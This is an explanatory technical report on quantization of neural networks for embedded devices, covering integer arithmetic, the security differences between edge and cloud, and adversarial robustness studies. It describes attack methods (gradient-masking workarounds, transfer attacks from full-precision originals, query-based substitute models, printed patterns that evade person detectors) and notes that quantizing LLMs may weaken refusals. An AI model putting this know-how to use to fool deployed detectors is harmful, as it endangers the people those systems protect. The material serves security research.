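# Robustness and security of quantized neural networks on embedded devices

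## What is a quantized neural network, and how does it run on an embedded device?

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, which are numbers set during training, then adds up the products and passes the results on. The numbers passed between layers are called activations, and they change with every input. Training normally produces a full-precision model, in which each weight and activation is a 32-bit floating-point number, the computer's version of scientific notation. Quantization replaces these numbers with small integers, usually of 8 bits, and does the arithmetic on the integers.

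An embedded device is a computer inside another product, such as a camera, a robot or a car. This report also includes phones, because they are also short of memory and battery power. Quantization rounds every number in the network, so the network on the device computes a slightly different function from the one its developers trained and tested. Most of the safety questions about quantized networks are about where the two functions differ and by how much.

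### Memory and energy

*A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (Le, Le and Vo, 2026) uses the STM32F746 as its standard microcontroller, a single chip that holds a processor and all its memory. The chip has 320 KB of working memory (SRAM), which holds the activations while the network runs, and 1 MB of flash storage for the weights and the program. At full precision, MobileNetV2, an image classifier designed for phones, needs 6.8 MB of working memory and 13.6 MB of storage. INT8, the 8-bit integer format, cuts these to 1.7 MB and 3.4 MB, but 1.7 MB is still about five times the chip's working memory. Developers therefore also shrink the network and the input image, so a model on a microcontroller is usually both quantized and very small.

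Quantization also saves energy. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) puts one INT8 multiplication and addition at 0.1 picojoules on a recent chip, against 1.7 in 32-bit floating point. Reading the weights from a separate memory chip takes far more energy. At the paper's figure of 7 picojoules per bit, a 32-bit weight takes 224 picojoules to read and an 8-bit weight takes 56. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) uses a figure for memory access nearly three times as high, and finds that memory access energy stayed flat over several chip generations while the energy of arithmetic fell about threefold. With either figure, most of the saving comes from moving fewer bits.

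### From a real number to an integer

The usual scheme comes from Google. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, described it for TensorFlow Lite, the company's software for running networks on phones. In the notation of Dhahri and Urban (2025), in *Quant-Trim in Practice*, a real number x becomes an integer q, and q converts back to an approximation x̂, as follows:

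q = clip(round(x/s) + z, q_min, q_max)

x̂ = s · (q − z)

The scale s is the distance between neighbouring values on the integer grid. The zero point z is the integer that represents exactly 0. Clipping replaces any value outside the format's range with the nearest limit. The range is −128 to 127 for INT8 and −8 to 7 for INT4. A number inside the range changes by at most s/2.

Suppose the weights of a layer lie between −0.635 and 0.635, and one of them is 0.237. Weights usually have a zero point of 0 and use a symmetric range, −127 to 127, so the INT8 scale is 0.635/127 = 0.005. Dividing 0.237 by 0.005 gives 47.4, which rounds to 47 and converts back to 0.235. Symmetric INT4 uses only the integers from −7 to 7, so its scale is 0.635/7, or about 0.091. Dividing the same weight by this scale gives 2.6, which rounds to 3 and converts back to 0.272. The error grows from under 1% of the weight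 to 15%, and every weight between −0.045 and 0.045 becomes zero.

The largest weight sets the scale, so small weights lose precision when they share a scale with much larger ones. Per-tensor quantization uses one scale for all the weights in a layer, while per-channel quantization uses a separate scale for each output channel, the group of weights that computes one output feature. Jacob and colleagues found layers in which the ranges of different channels differed by more than a factor of 100. If the largest weight in some channel of the example above were 0.00635, a shared scale of 0.005 would leave that channel with only three possible values, −1, 0 and 1. With its own scale, the channel could use all 255 values. For LiteRT, Google's successor to TensorFlow Lite, the current *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* requires per-channel scales for the weights of convolutions (layers that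 slide a small filter across an image) and one scale per array for activations.

### One layer in integer arithmetic

For example, a layer might compute one output from two inputs, 1.5 and 0.8, with weights of 0.237 and −0.412 and a bias of 0.1, which is a constant added to the weighted sum of the inputs. At full precision, the output is 0.1259.

Let the activations have a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of −128, which covers the values from 0 to 5.1. The inputs become −53 and −88, and the weights, at the scale of 0.005, become 47 and −82. The chip then goes through these steps:

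1. It multiplies 8-bit integers and adds the products: 47 × (−53) + (−82) × (−88) = 4725. Each product can reach about 16,000 in size, far too much for 8 bits, so the running total has 32 bits.
2. It corrects for the zero point of the inputs by subtracting 4480, which leaves 245. The correction depends only on the weights and the zero point, so the converter can work it out in advance.
3. It adds the bias, which is a 32-bit integer. Its scale is the product of the input scale and the weight scale, here 0.0001, so 0.1 becomes 1000 and the total becomes 1245.
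4. It rescales the total to the grid of the output. If the output also has a scale of 0.02, the multiplier is 0.0001/0.02 = 0.005, and 1245 becomes 6.225.
5. It rounds to 6, adds the output's zero point of −128 and stores −122, clipping if necessary.

The stored −122 stands for 0.12, close to the true 0.1259. The multiplier in the fourth step is a fraction, but the chip can apply it without floating-point arithmetic. Jacob and colleagues write it as a number between 0.5 and 1 divided by a power of two (here 0.64/2⁷), so the chip can multiply by an integer and then shift the bits to the right. Chips differ in how they round at this step, so two chips can give different outputs for the same model. The clipping in the last step often also performs ReLU, an operation many networks use after each layer to set negative results to zero. When −128 stands for zero, every negative result falls below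 the range, and clipping sets it to zero.

The bias stays at 32 bits because it is added to many outputs, and an error in it shifts all of them in the same direction. A rounding error in a weight affects one product, and such errors partly cancel in the sum. Biases are also few, so the extra bits take little memory. However, their precision and their effect on many outputs make them an attractive target for deliberate corruption.

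Normalization values rescale and shift a layer's results to keep training stable. For batch normalization, the most common kind, the converter multiplies the rescaling factor into the weights before quantizing them and merges the shift into the bias. Normalization values that it cannot merge usually stay in a wider format. Models with lower precision can also keep some values in a wider format. *Is 4 Bits Enough for EEG Sleep Staging?* (2026), which tests 4-bit and 8-bit formats on brain recordings, counts 32-bit floating-point biases in the storage of its compressed models.

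### Quantizing after training or during it

Post-training quantization converts a finished network without training it further. A developer can compute the scales for the weights directly from their values. Activations depend on the input, so the developer runs a sample of typical data through the network, records the range of each layer's activations and sets their scales from those ranges. Jacob and colleagues found that the method worked well enough for large models but significantly reduced the accuracy of small ones, the kind that fits on a microcontroller. A few extreme weights can cause this loss, because they stretch the scale and leave a coarser grid for all the other weights.

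Quantization-aware training includes rounding in the training process. The network keeps its weights in floating point so that training can adjust them by tiny amounts, but it computes its output with rounded copies. Training therefore finds weights that still work well when rounded. It adjusts the weights using gradients, which measure how the error would change if a weight moved slightly. Because a slight change usually leaves the rounded weight the same, the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The standard remedy is the straight-through estimator, which computes gradients as if the weights were not rounded but still uses the rounded weights to compute the output.

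With this method, the image classifier ResNet-50 scored 74.9% on the ImageNet benchmark in INT8, against 76.4% at full precision. Using fewer bits lowered accuracy further, and reducing the bits in the weights did more harm than reducing them in the activations. In Jacob and colleagues' classifier of facial attributes, cutting the weights to 4 bits while keeping 8-bit activations lowered average precision by 11.4% relative to the original. Cutting the activations to 4 bits while keeping 8-bit weights lowered it by 3.5%. These results are from 2017, and developers have since used even fewer bits. *Compressing an 11B VLM to 2.7-bit weights for Arm mobile CPUs* (Bhoot, 2026) describes an 11-billion-parameter model for phones that relies on quantization-aware training to retain accuracy at an average of 2.7 bits per weight.

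### The range of devices

Neural networks can run on chips much smaller than the STM32F746. *From Compression to Deployment* (2026) uses the MSP430G2553, which has 512 bytes of working memory and no multiplication circuit, so software has to do each multiplication through simpler operations. Most published work on microcontrollers uses larger chips with a few hundred kilobytes of memory.

Some newer microcontrollers include an NPU, a block of circuits made for the multiplications and additions of neural networks. *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (Fanariotis, Orphanoudakis and Fotopoulos, 2025) compares the same models on one such chip with and without its NPU. With the NPU, MobileNetV2 took 8 milliseconds per image instead of 320 and used about a fiftieth of the energy. A tiny network for reading handwritten digits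 slowed from 3.2 to 5.2 milliseconds, because the fixed time needed to start the NPU was longer than the time it saved.

Phones have gigabytes of memory, but an app can count on only part of it. An engineer who builds models for phones puts the reliable share at around 2 GB on a phone with 8 GB (Separate Concerns, *Mobile AI is different*, 2026). A network can run on the phone's main processor, graphics processor or NPU, and developers may split one model among them. Robots and industrial cameras often carry boards that have a graphics processor or NPU and draw 5 to 25 watts, according to Le and colleagues.

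Driver-assistance computers in cars are at the top of the range. They process several cameras at once and have accelerators closer to those in a data centre. At this end of the range, networks may use small floating-point formats as well as integers. NVIDIA's *Quantization Schemes*, part of its compiler documentation, lists 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats alongside INT8 and INT4. The floating-point formats space their values closely near zero and more widely far from it, so a network that runs in INT8 on a camera may be rounded to a different set of values in a car.

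### From trained model to device

A trained network passes through a sequence of programs before it runs on the chip, and each program can change the network's numbers. PyTorch's *Efficient Edge AI on Arm CPUs and NPUs* (2026) describes one such sequence for Arm's Ethos-U family of NPUs. The developer exports the model as a fixed graph of operations and quantizes it with a tool specific to that NPU. A converter rewrites the graph using a small standard set of operations, and a compiler turns it into commands for the hardware. The main processor runs any operations the NPU does not support. In PyTorch's demonstration, inserting a single unsupported layer into MobileNetV2 split the model into several segments, some running on the NPU and some on the processor.

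On a plain microcontroller, a small program such as TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers steps through the layers and calls an integer kernel for each one. This kernel is a routine that multiplies, sums and rounds in the way that suits the chip. Other tools generate code for one model instead of using a general-purpose program. Phone hardware varies so much that the software often generates its kernels on the device. When it does, the app's developer never sees the exact code that runs on a given customer's phone.

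Le and colleagues note that each accelerator board they surveyed needs its own conversion, quantization and compilation, and that no common format works equally well on all of them. A company that puts one trained model on five kinds of device will in practice ship five quantized versions of it.

### Adversarial examples and attackers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. The alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. It can also be a physical object. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), cites printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition and black-and-white stickers that hid a road sign from a classifier.

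Let f(x) be the class that the model assigns to an input x it classifies correctly. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bound ε is the perturbation budget, and ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change. Researchers mostly measure either the largest change to any single pixel or the overall length of δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Under the first measure, a budget of 8/255 means that no pixel may change by more than 8 of its 255 brightness steps. In a targeted attack, f(x + δ) must equal one particular wrong class. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, also state the problem as a search for the smallest δ that changes the answer. A robustness figure means little without its budget, since almost any classifier fails if the changes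 are large enough.

It also depends on what the attacker knows. Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, a study of attacks on microcontroller models, separate three cases:

- A white-box attacker knows the architecture and all the parameters, including the scales and zero points. Such an attacker can normally compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to raise the model's error.
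- A grey-box attacker sees only the model's confidence scores for each class, and can estimate gradients by changing the input a little and watching the scores move.
- A black-box attacker sees only the final answer, and has to feel out where it flips.

Papers define "black-box" and "grey-box" differently. NIST counts an attacker who sees confidence scores as black-box and reserves "grey-box" for partial knowledge of the model or its data, so the definitions need checking before figures from different papers are compared. Even in the black-box setting, where the attacker knows the least, NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier.

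An attacker can also succeed without the target's parameters if an attack transfers, meaning that adversarial examples built on one model also fool another. The attacker usually trains or obtains a substitute model, uses full knowledge of it to build adversarial examples, and tries them on the target. The obvious substitute for a quantized model is its full-precision original, which developers often download from a public collection. Costa and Pinto use this approach even for their white-box attacks. They argue that the integer formats on microcontrollers rule out exact gradients, so even an attacker who has every parameter of the quantized model must convert it back to floating point, attack the converted copy, and hope that the adversarial examples still work after rounding.

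## How do the safety and security needs of a model on a device differ from those of a model in the cloud?

An attacker's options depend partly on where the model runs. A cloud model runs on a company's servers and receives its inputs over a network. The company keeps the model file, sees every request and can replace the model for all its customers at once. A model on a device runs on hardware that someone else holds. The main differences are these:

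| | Model in the cloud | Model on a device |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and model file | The provider holds both | Whoever has the device holds both |
| Repeated queries | The provider can count and block them | Only the speed of the hardware limits them |
| Filters and logs | The provider can screen and record every request | Small devices have little room for either, and records may never reach the developer |
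| Fixing a flaw | The provider changes the model on its servers | Every device has to receive and install an update |
| Loss of the network | The service stops | The model keeps running |
| Private data | Inputs leave the user's hands | Inputs can stay on the device |
| A wrong answer | Usually reaches a person or another program first | May move a brake or a steering wheel within a fraction of a second |

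Many products mix the two. A robotaxi, for example, runs its driving models on board but can send a question to staff in an office.

### Physical access and repeated queries

Someone who holds a device can query its model as often as the hardware allows. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long a useful number of queries would take on three microcontroller boards. In its black-box attack, the attacker has the device for a short time, feeds in 50,000 images in place of the camera's signal and trains a substitute model on the outputs.

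The queries would take about 3.4 hours on the slowest board and half an hour on the fastest, where the main limit was the camera sensor's rate of 30 images per second. After that, the attacker can build adversarial examples on the substitute model without using the device. With perturbations of up to 8/255, these examples cut the accuracy of an INT8 classifier of everyday objects from 85.3% to 38.0%. The accuracy of a person detector fell less, from 86.1% to 73.4%.

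A cloud provider would see the same 50,000 requests and could slow them down or close the account. But an attacker can spread the requests over many accounts. Fooling a classifier typically takes 1,000 requests or fewer, according to NIST, and so few would be hard to notice on a busy service.

Physical access also lets people copy or alter the model file, unless encryption or isolated hardware prevents it. Owners can replace the software altogether, so a developer can test its own releases but not every version that owners install. For example, the company comma.ai sells a driver-assistance device that owners install in their own cars, and its software, openpilot, is open source. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that one of the fatal crashes happened in Louisiana in February 2026, and that comma.ai said the device appeared to have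 been running third-party software.

### Records of what the model did

A cloud provider can log each input and answer and run a second model to screen them. A microcontroller with a few hundred kilobytes of working memory rarely has room for a second model or a long log. Bigger devices have the space, but their developers may still not find out what went wrong.

After investigating crashes of Ford cars with partial automation, for example, the US National Transportation Safety Board, NTSB (2026), criticised the lack of any federal requirement to record data in such cars. It also found that manufacturers knew too little about crashes in which their systems were operating. According to Lambert, the road safety regulator NHTSA identified the pattern in the comma.ai case by combining companies' crash reports, a consumer complaint and inquiries to police.

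Better records would reduce privacy, because the images and sounds that would explain a failure are often the private data the device is supposed to keep local.

### Repairs

Huckelberry and colleagues call firmware updates "difficult or impossible" for many embedded systems, such as smart doorbells, parking monitors and industrial sensors. Some of these devices have no network connection, and others have owners who never install updates.

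A company that operates its own fleet can update it much faster. NHTSA began investigating robotaxi developer Avride's driving system on 6 May 2026, after 16 crashes. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* reports that NHTSA received Avride's recall of 223 vehicles on 20 August, and that the whole fleet was due to have new software by 31 August. The installation deadline was therefore 11 days after the recall, whereas the recall came three and a half months after the investigation began. A cloud provider would save most of those 11 days, but it would still have to find the fault and test the correction.

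A delivered update may not work. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars to correct their Autopilot software. Quartz reported that regulators opened a new investigation after cars with the correction crashed. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigators also told Tesla they could not find a difference between the driver warnings before and after the recall.

Older hardware may be unable to run the correction. Tesla has updated the software that detects when glare, fog or dust has degraded a camera's view. In its current investigation, NHTSA (2026) is asking which cars have the update and which are compatible with it. On phones, the obstacle is often the size of the download. Users have to download the model themselves, and Separate Concerns warns that adoption will "plummet" if it is too large. The same problem applies to a corrected model, which users also have to download.

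### Privacy, latency and network failures

Running a model on the device has advantages. Costa and Pinto point out that local processing exposes less private data, because the data doesn't have to travel over a network. It also makes response times more predictable, because they don't depend on the available bandwidth. A developer can measure how long the model takes to run on the chip and design the rest of the system around that figure. A system that has to brake or stop a machine by a deadline needs this kind of guarantee.

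A device can also keep working when the network or a central server fails, provided that it can finish its task alone. Waymo's robotaxis could not always finish their task alone during a power cut in December 2025. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights across the city. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, according to a company statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre.

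Waymo then told the fleet to pull over and park, and later announced an update that would let the cars cross such junctions "more decisively", Smart Cities Dive reported. The models on board had kept running throughout, but the cars relied on the same remote staff, and the power cut had caused the same uncertainty in many cars at once. Some of the stopped cars also blocked each other, so staff might have had to move one before freeing another.

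After Waymo's San Francisco outage, Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies automated driving safety, argued that regulators should require proof that robotaxis would cope with a larger emergency, such as an earthquake (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

### What a wrong answer costs, and who can intervene

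Many cloud models give their answers to a person, who can read them before acting, while a driving model's output goes to the steering and brakes. One of the Ford cars in the NTSB's investigation was travelling at 72 miles per hour, or 32 metres per second. At that speed, a car would travel about 10 metres in the 320 milliseconds that MobileNetV2 needed on a microcontroller without an NPU.

The consequences of driving-system failures are unusually well documented because US regulators publish their investigations. These investigations show how much protection a human overseer provides in four different arrangements, but they concern whole driving systems and do not isolate the effect of quantization.

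Drivers install comma.ai's openpilot system themselves. NHTSA's investigation of the company covers about 30,000 devices. In five crashes, cars running openpilot hit stopped or slow-moving vehicles in their own lane. Three people died and 11 others were injured. The driver is supposed to stay alert and be ready to take over, but Lambert notes that the company also advertised "hands free driving" and software that can go for hours without intervention.

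**A driver whose car came with the system.** Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) relies on cameras, and NHTSA has linked it to nine crashes in reduced visibility, one of them fatal. The driver again has to correct any mistake, but can become less attentive when the system usually works well. In one of the Ford crashes, in Philadelphia, the driver did not react to stopped vehicles ahead. The NTSB attributed this to a possible combination of substance use, speeding and disengagement from driving, probably through phone use and too much reliance on the automation.

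A safety monitor was in the driver's seat in all 16 of the Avride crashes that led NHTSA to open its investigation. The cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for traffic and struck objects that partly blocked the lane. One crash caused a minor injury. The monitors were trained and had no job other than watching the system, but they did not prevent these crashes. How many other crashes monitors have prevented is unknown.

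Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The car has no permanently attached brake pedal, accelerator or steering wheel. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes the inquiry that NHTSA opened the same day into how Tesla had certified the car. Nobody inside can brake or steer in the usual way, so the car's software, or someone outside the car, has to handle a wrong answer from the model.

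A different problem with smaller devices is that a model's failure can go unnoticed. Costa and Pinto mention seizure and forest-fire detection among the newer uses of microcontroller models. If such a detector misses a seizure or a fire, no alarm sounds, and the people who could have helped may not know about it. The harm then depends on whether someone else notices in time.

### One flaw in a million cameras

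Suppose that a company sells a million security cameras, and that its person detector often misses people in dark raincoats.

In the cloud version, every camera sends its images to the company's servers. After the first complaint, staff can find the missed person in the stored images and search for similar cases. They then test a corrected model and put it on the servers, which updates detection for every camera. If the new model is worse, they can restore the old one. However, the company collects images from a million homes and businesses, and a server failure stops detection for all the cameras at once. The traffic is also heavy. Even with colour images of only 96 by 96 pixels, the size Costa and Pinto's person detector uses, one image per second from each camera would amount to about 28 gigabytes per second before compression.

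When the model runs on the camera, the images stay there, and the camera keeps working if the internet connection fails. But a camera that saves pictures only when it detects someone has no record of the people it misses, so the company may learn of the flaw only after a burglary. It then has to retrain the model, quantize it again for each chip in its product range, check every version and send the update to the cameras. If 95% of one million cameras install the update, 50,000 still have the flaw.

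An attacker can buy one camera, test it in private for as long as necessary, and then use any successful attack against every other camera with the same model. Huckelberry and colleagues warn of patterns printed on clothing that would hide the wearer from such detectors. Their experiments used digitally altered images, so the fall from 86.1% to 73.4% does not show how well a printed pattern would work at different distances and in different light. A cloud model could have the same weakness, and it would also affect every customer, but the provider might notice the attacker's trial runs and can change the model soon after the first report.

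### Language models at the edge

Phones and local computers now also run language models. Part of these models' safety comes from training them to refuse harmful requests. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the methods that fit these models onto small hardware also weaken their security, an effect it calls the "Security-Efficiency Paradox".

The survey's argument begins with three demands that a model makes on small hardware: the memory needed for its weights, the computation needed to process long texts (which grows with the square of the text's length), and the computation needed to generate each new word. Developers respond by quantizing the model, removing some of its weights, splitting it between a device and a server, or adapting it with a small set of extra weights. The survey describes the risks of each method.

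When a model is split between a device and the cloud, the device computes the first layers and sends the resulting activations to a server. Someone who intercepts them may be able to reconstruct the user's text. Splitting the model after the first few layers makes this easier, but splitting it near the end leaves the device with over 90% of the computation. Adding random noise to the activations can hide the text, but enough noise to do so usually ruins the model's answer.

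Adapting a model on the device creates other risks. The weights this adds may take up only a few megabytes and contain mostly what the model learned from the user's private data, which makes them a convenient target for theft. Repeated local training can also weaken the model's refusals. The survey supports these claims with reasoning and citations but does not test them. It also proposes that, for secure deployment, the model must fit the device's limits on memory, speed and text length, or the developer is "forced into unsafe optimizations". This rule assumes, without adding evidence, that the optimizations are unsafe.

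The experiments compare six models before and after INT4 quantization. One, a version of Llama, was already 4-bit in the "full precision" test, so only five comparisons are useful. Judging by the memory figures, even the originals in these five used 16-bit numbers rather than 32-bit ones. The survey measured refusals with ten harmful prompts. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

| Model | Refusals out of 10 | Memory (GB) | Time per token (ms) |
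|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 2 → 3 | 7.12 → 2.11 | 83 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 → 10 | 2.88 → 1.08 | 43 → 96 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9 → 8 | 4.88 → 2.08 | 36 → 69 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 9 → 9 | 9.52 → 6.29 | 103 → 165 |
| Granite-4.1-3B | 9 → 10 | 6.35 → 2.00 | 57 → 85 |

The refusals do not support Huang and colleagues' claim that these results validate the paradox. Quantization changed no model's refusals by more than one prompt, and two of the three changes were improvements. However, ten prompts are too few to rule out a real loss of safety. Phi-3.5-mini was by far the least safe model both before and after quantization.

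The memory savings are clear, and they matter on a phone where an app can count on about 2 GB. Only Qwen2.5-1.5B fits comfortably within that. Scores on a broad multiple-choice test fell by 0.9 to 4.1 percentage points. Four of the five models also became slower, although the survey's text describes some of them as faster. For example, it reports a 47% improvement for Gemma-2-2B, whose time per token nearly doubled. The energy results are not independent evidence, because the survey calculated them by multiplying the time by an assumed power of 50 watts.

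The privacy test is harder to interpret. The survey placed 30 unusual strings in the models' prompts and checked whether the models then predicted them better than random strings. The scores are meant to show how much training data a model has memorised, but putting a string in the prompt can make it predictable even if it was never in the training data. All the tests ran on a T4, a data-centre graphics processor, through Google's Colab service, so speeds on a phone or an embedded board could be quite different, especially if its NPU can compute directly in INT4.

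## Does quantization make a network easier or harder to fool with altered inputs?

Quantization rounds the values inside a network, which can either erase or enlarge the effect of a change that an attacker makes to the input. Suppose that values are rounded to the nearest 0.1. If the attack raises a value from 0.12 to 0.14, both numbers round to 0.1 and the change disappears. If it raises a value from 0.14 to 0.16, the two numbers round to 0.1 and 0.2, so a change of 0.02 becomes a change of 0.1, which is five times larger.

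Over many values, the two effects roughly cancel. With a step of 0.1, a change of 0.02 crosses a rounding threshold about one time in five. If an attacker raises 1,000 values by 0.02 each, about 800 of the changes vanish and about 200 grow to 0.1. The total change is still about 20, the same as without rounding. Many attacks change nearly every pixel a little, so rounding alone barely weakens them unless the grid is very coarse. The INT8 grid is fairly fine, with 256 values, enough to represent every brightness level of an ordinary digital photograph.

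*Defensive Quantization* (2019) compared the activations that clean and adversarial images produce. Rounding the activations reduced the difference between them when the perturbation was small, but increased it when the perturbation was above a certain threshold. The difference also grows from layer to layer, so a perturbation that starts below the threshold can end up above it.

In the direct comparisons described below, INT8 models were no easier to fool than full-precision models. Huang and colleagues argue that rounding errors and perturbations reinforce each other from layer to layer, which would make quantized models easier to fool, but rounding errors have no general tendency to point in the direction the attacker wants.

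### How rounding hides the gradient

Most attacks rely on gradients, but rounding turns the model's smooth slopes into steps. Huckelberry and colleagues point out that the gradient is zero on the flat part of a step, which gives the attacker no direction, and is undefined at the jump between two steps.

A grey-box attacker can estimate a gradient by moving the input a small distance h each way and dividing the difference in output by 2h. With the grid from the example and h = 0.01, around 0.12 the attacker compares 0.11 with 0.13. Both round to 0.1, so the estimate is 0. Around 0.15 the attacker compares 0.14 with 0.16, and the estimate is 0.1/0.02 = 5. The true slope is 1 in both places. A smaller h increases the error around 0.15, where h = 0.001 would give an estimate of 50.

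Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are not useful to an attacker. The model then looks more robust than it is, because adversarial examples still exist but the attack doesn't find them. One sign of masking is that adversarial examples made on another model work better than a direct attack on the target. Another is that giving the attack more steps doesn't help. Attackers can get around masking by using the straight-through estimator, which ignores rounding when computing gradients, by averaging over many random probes, or by building a substitute model with usable gradients.

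*Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) shows how robust a quantized network can falsely appear. It tests the extreme case, networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The basic attack, PGD, takes many small steps along the gradient while keeping the change to the image within a limit, here 8/255. PGD cut the accuracy of VGG-16, a full-precision image classifier, from 93.3% to almost zero. A version with 1-bit weights and activations still scored 78.0%, and it scored 59.3% even when PGD had 20 random starting points for each image.

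But adversarial examples built on the full-precision networks fooled the 1-bit networks more often than direct attacks did. Gupta and Ajanthan traced the direct attacks' failure to the 1-bit networks' overconfidence. These attacks follow a gradient that depends on how far the model's probability for the correct class falls short of 1. If the model's raw scores are 20 for the correct class and 0 for the only other class, the shortfall is about 0.000000002 and the gradient is nearly zero. Dividing both scores by 10 raises the shortfall to 0.12 without changing the model's answer. With this kind of rescaling, gradient attacks on the 1-bit networks succeeded almost every time.

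### Networks with one to four bits

In 2019, Bernhard and colleagues compared several attacks on 1-, 2-, 3- and 4-bit networks. They trained each network separately, on CIFAR-10 or on photographs of house numbers. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that the networks classified correctly when both weights and activations had few bits.

| Attack | How it chooses a direction | Full precision | 1 bit | 2 to 4 bits |
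|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89 | 79 | 87–88 |
| FGSM | One step along the gradient | 12 | 66 | 17–19 |
| BIM | Many small steps along the gradient | 7 | 66 | 6–11 |
| Carlini-Wagner | Searches for a small change that works, using gradients | 3 | 11 | 5–9 |
| SPSA | Estimates the gradient from random changes to the whole image | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| ZOO | Estimates the gradient one pixel at a time | 0 | 56 | 73–83 |

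SPSA and ZOO both work without the model's gradients, but against networks with 2 to 4 bits, SPSA succeeded on every image tested while ZOO mostly failed. Testing with ZOO alone would therefore make these networks look more robust than they are. SPSA copes better with a jagged surface because it changes all the pixels at once, while ZOO changes one pixel at a time, which often has no effect or causes a sudden jump.

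When Bernhard and colleagues rounded only the weights, ZOO succeeded on every image again. The steps in the network's output come from rounding the activations. With only the weights rounded, the network is still a smooth function of its input, apart from the corners that ReLU puts in any network. Gupta and Ajanthan found gradient masking in networks with 1-bit weights and full-precision activations, but they attributed it to overconfidence, which depends on how the network was trained.

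The 1-bit networks kept the most accuracy against every attack in the table except ZOO, against which networks with 2 to 4 bits kept more. However, the 1-bit networks' accuracy on clean images was 10 percentage points lower. Their lead over the full-precision network was 59 points against BIM but only 8 against Carlini-Wagner, and Gupta and Ajanthan's later results suggest that stronger attacks would remove much of the remaining lead. Bernhard and colleagues concluded that quantization alone offers very poor protection against an attacker who can use or query the model.

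### INT8 models on microcontrollers

Microcontrollers mostly run models that developers have converted to INT8 after training. Costa and Pinto tested three such models, one for classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, one for detecting people and one for recognising coffee plant diseases. They compared 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit versions of each under ten attacks. They tuned the attacks on the full-precision models and kept the same settings for the quantized ones, which may have weakened the attacks on the quantized models.

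In direct attacks, the INT8 versions often looked much harder to fool. For example, the Square Attack is a grey-box method that adds random coloured squares to an image and keeps those that increase the model's error. With a limit on the change to each pixel, it cut the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 6.1% at full precision and 16.4% at 16 bits. The INT8 version's accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 82.3%.

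Costa and Pinto then used the same attacks to build adversarial examples on the full-precision model and fed them to the INT8 version. The table shows the remaining accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10. The Boundary Attack and GeoDA are black-box methods.

| Attack | Full precision, direct | INT8, direct | INT8, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 24.7 | 87.5 | 39.6 |
| Square, limit on each pixel | 6.1 | 82.3 | 29.9 |
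| Square, limit on overall length | 47.3 | 67.8 | 56.3 |
| Boundary | 7.7 | 6.5 | 69.7 |
| GeoDA | 11.0 | 13.0 | 66.2 |

ZOO and the Square Attack were more effective against the INT8 model when they crafted their adversarial inputs on another model than when they attacked it directly, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. ZOO found no adversarial examples when it attacked the INT8 classifier directly. Both attacks rely on small changes in the confidence scores, but an INT8 model can report at most 256 different scores, so many small improvements don't change the score the attacker sees.

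The black-box attacks show the reverse pattern. They use only the model's final answer, so coarse scores don't hamper them, and they fooled the INT8 classifier about as often as the original. Their adversarial examples lie just past the point where the answer flips, and quantizing the model moves this point slightly. Neither method worked against any version of the person detector, including the full-precision one, so those tests don't measure the effect of quantization.

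Costa and Pinto also estimated that, on CIFAR-10, 70% of the gradient was exactly zero at full precision, 73% at 16 bits and 88% at 8 bits.

### Attacks that start from the full-precision original

Researchers give two reasons why adversarial examples built on the full-precision original may fail on the device. The first is quantization shift, where the target's rounding may remove a perturbation that worked on the original or change its size, as in the rounding example. The second is gradient misalignment, where the two models' errors rise fastest in different directions, so a change that harms one does less harm to the other. The usual measure of alignment is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

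Bernhard and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred poorly between networks, whose gradients had cosine similarities close to zero. On CIFAR-10, SPSA examples built on the full-precision network left the 4-bit network with 23% accuracy and the 1-bit network with 64%, while direct SPSA attacks left them with 0% and 16%. However, each quantized network was trained separately. Two networks can have different gradients because they learned different weights, and the experiment had no second full-precision network to show how much of the gap came from separate training.

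The most direct evidence on converted models comes from brain recordings. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, tested two small networks that guess which of four movements a person is imagining. They compared each full-precision network with an INT8 version of the same network, and measured how well attacks carry over with a ratio:

transfer efficiency = (clean accuracy − accuracy under transferred attack) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under direct attack)

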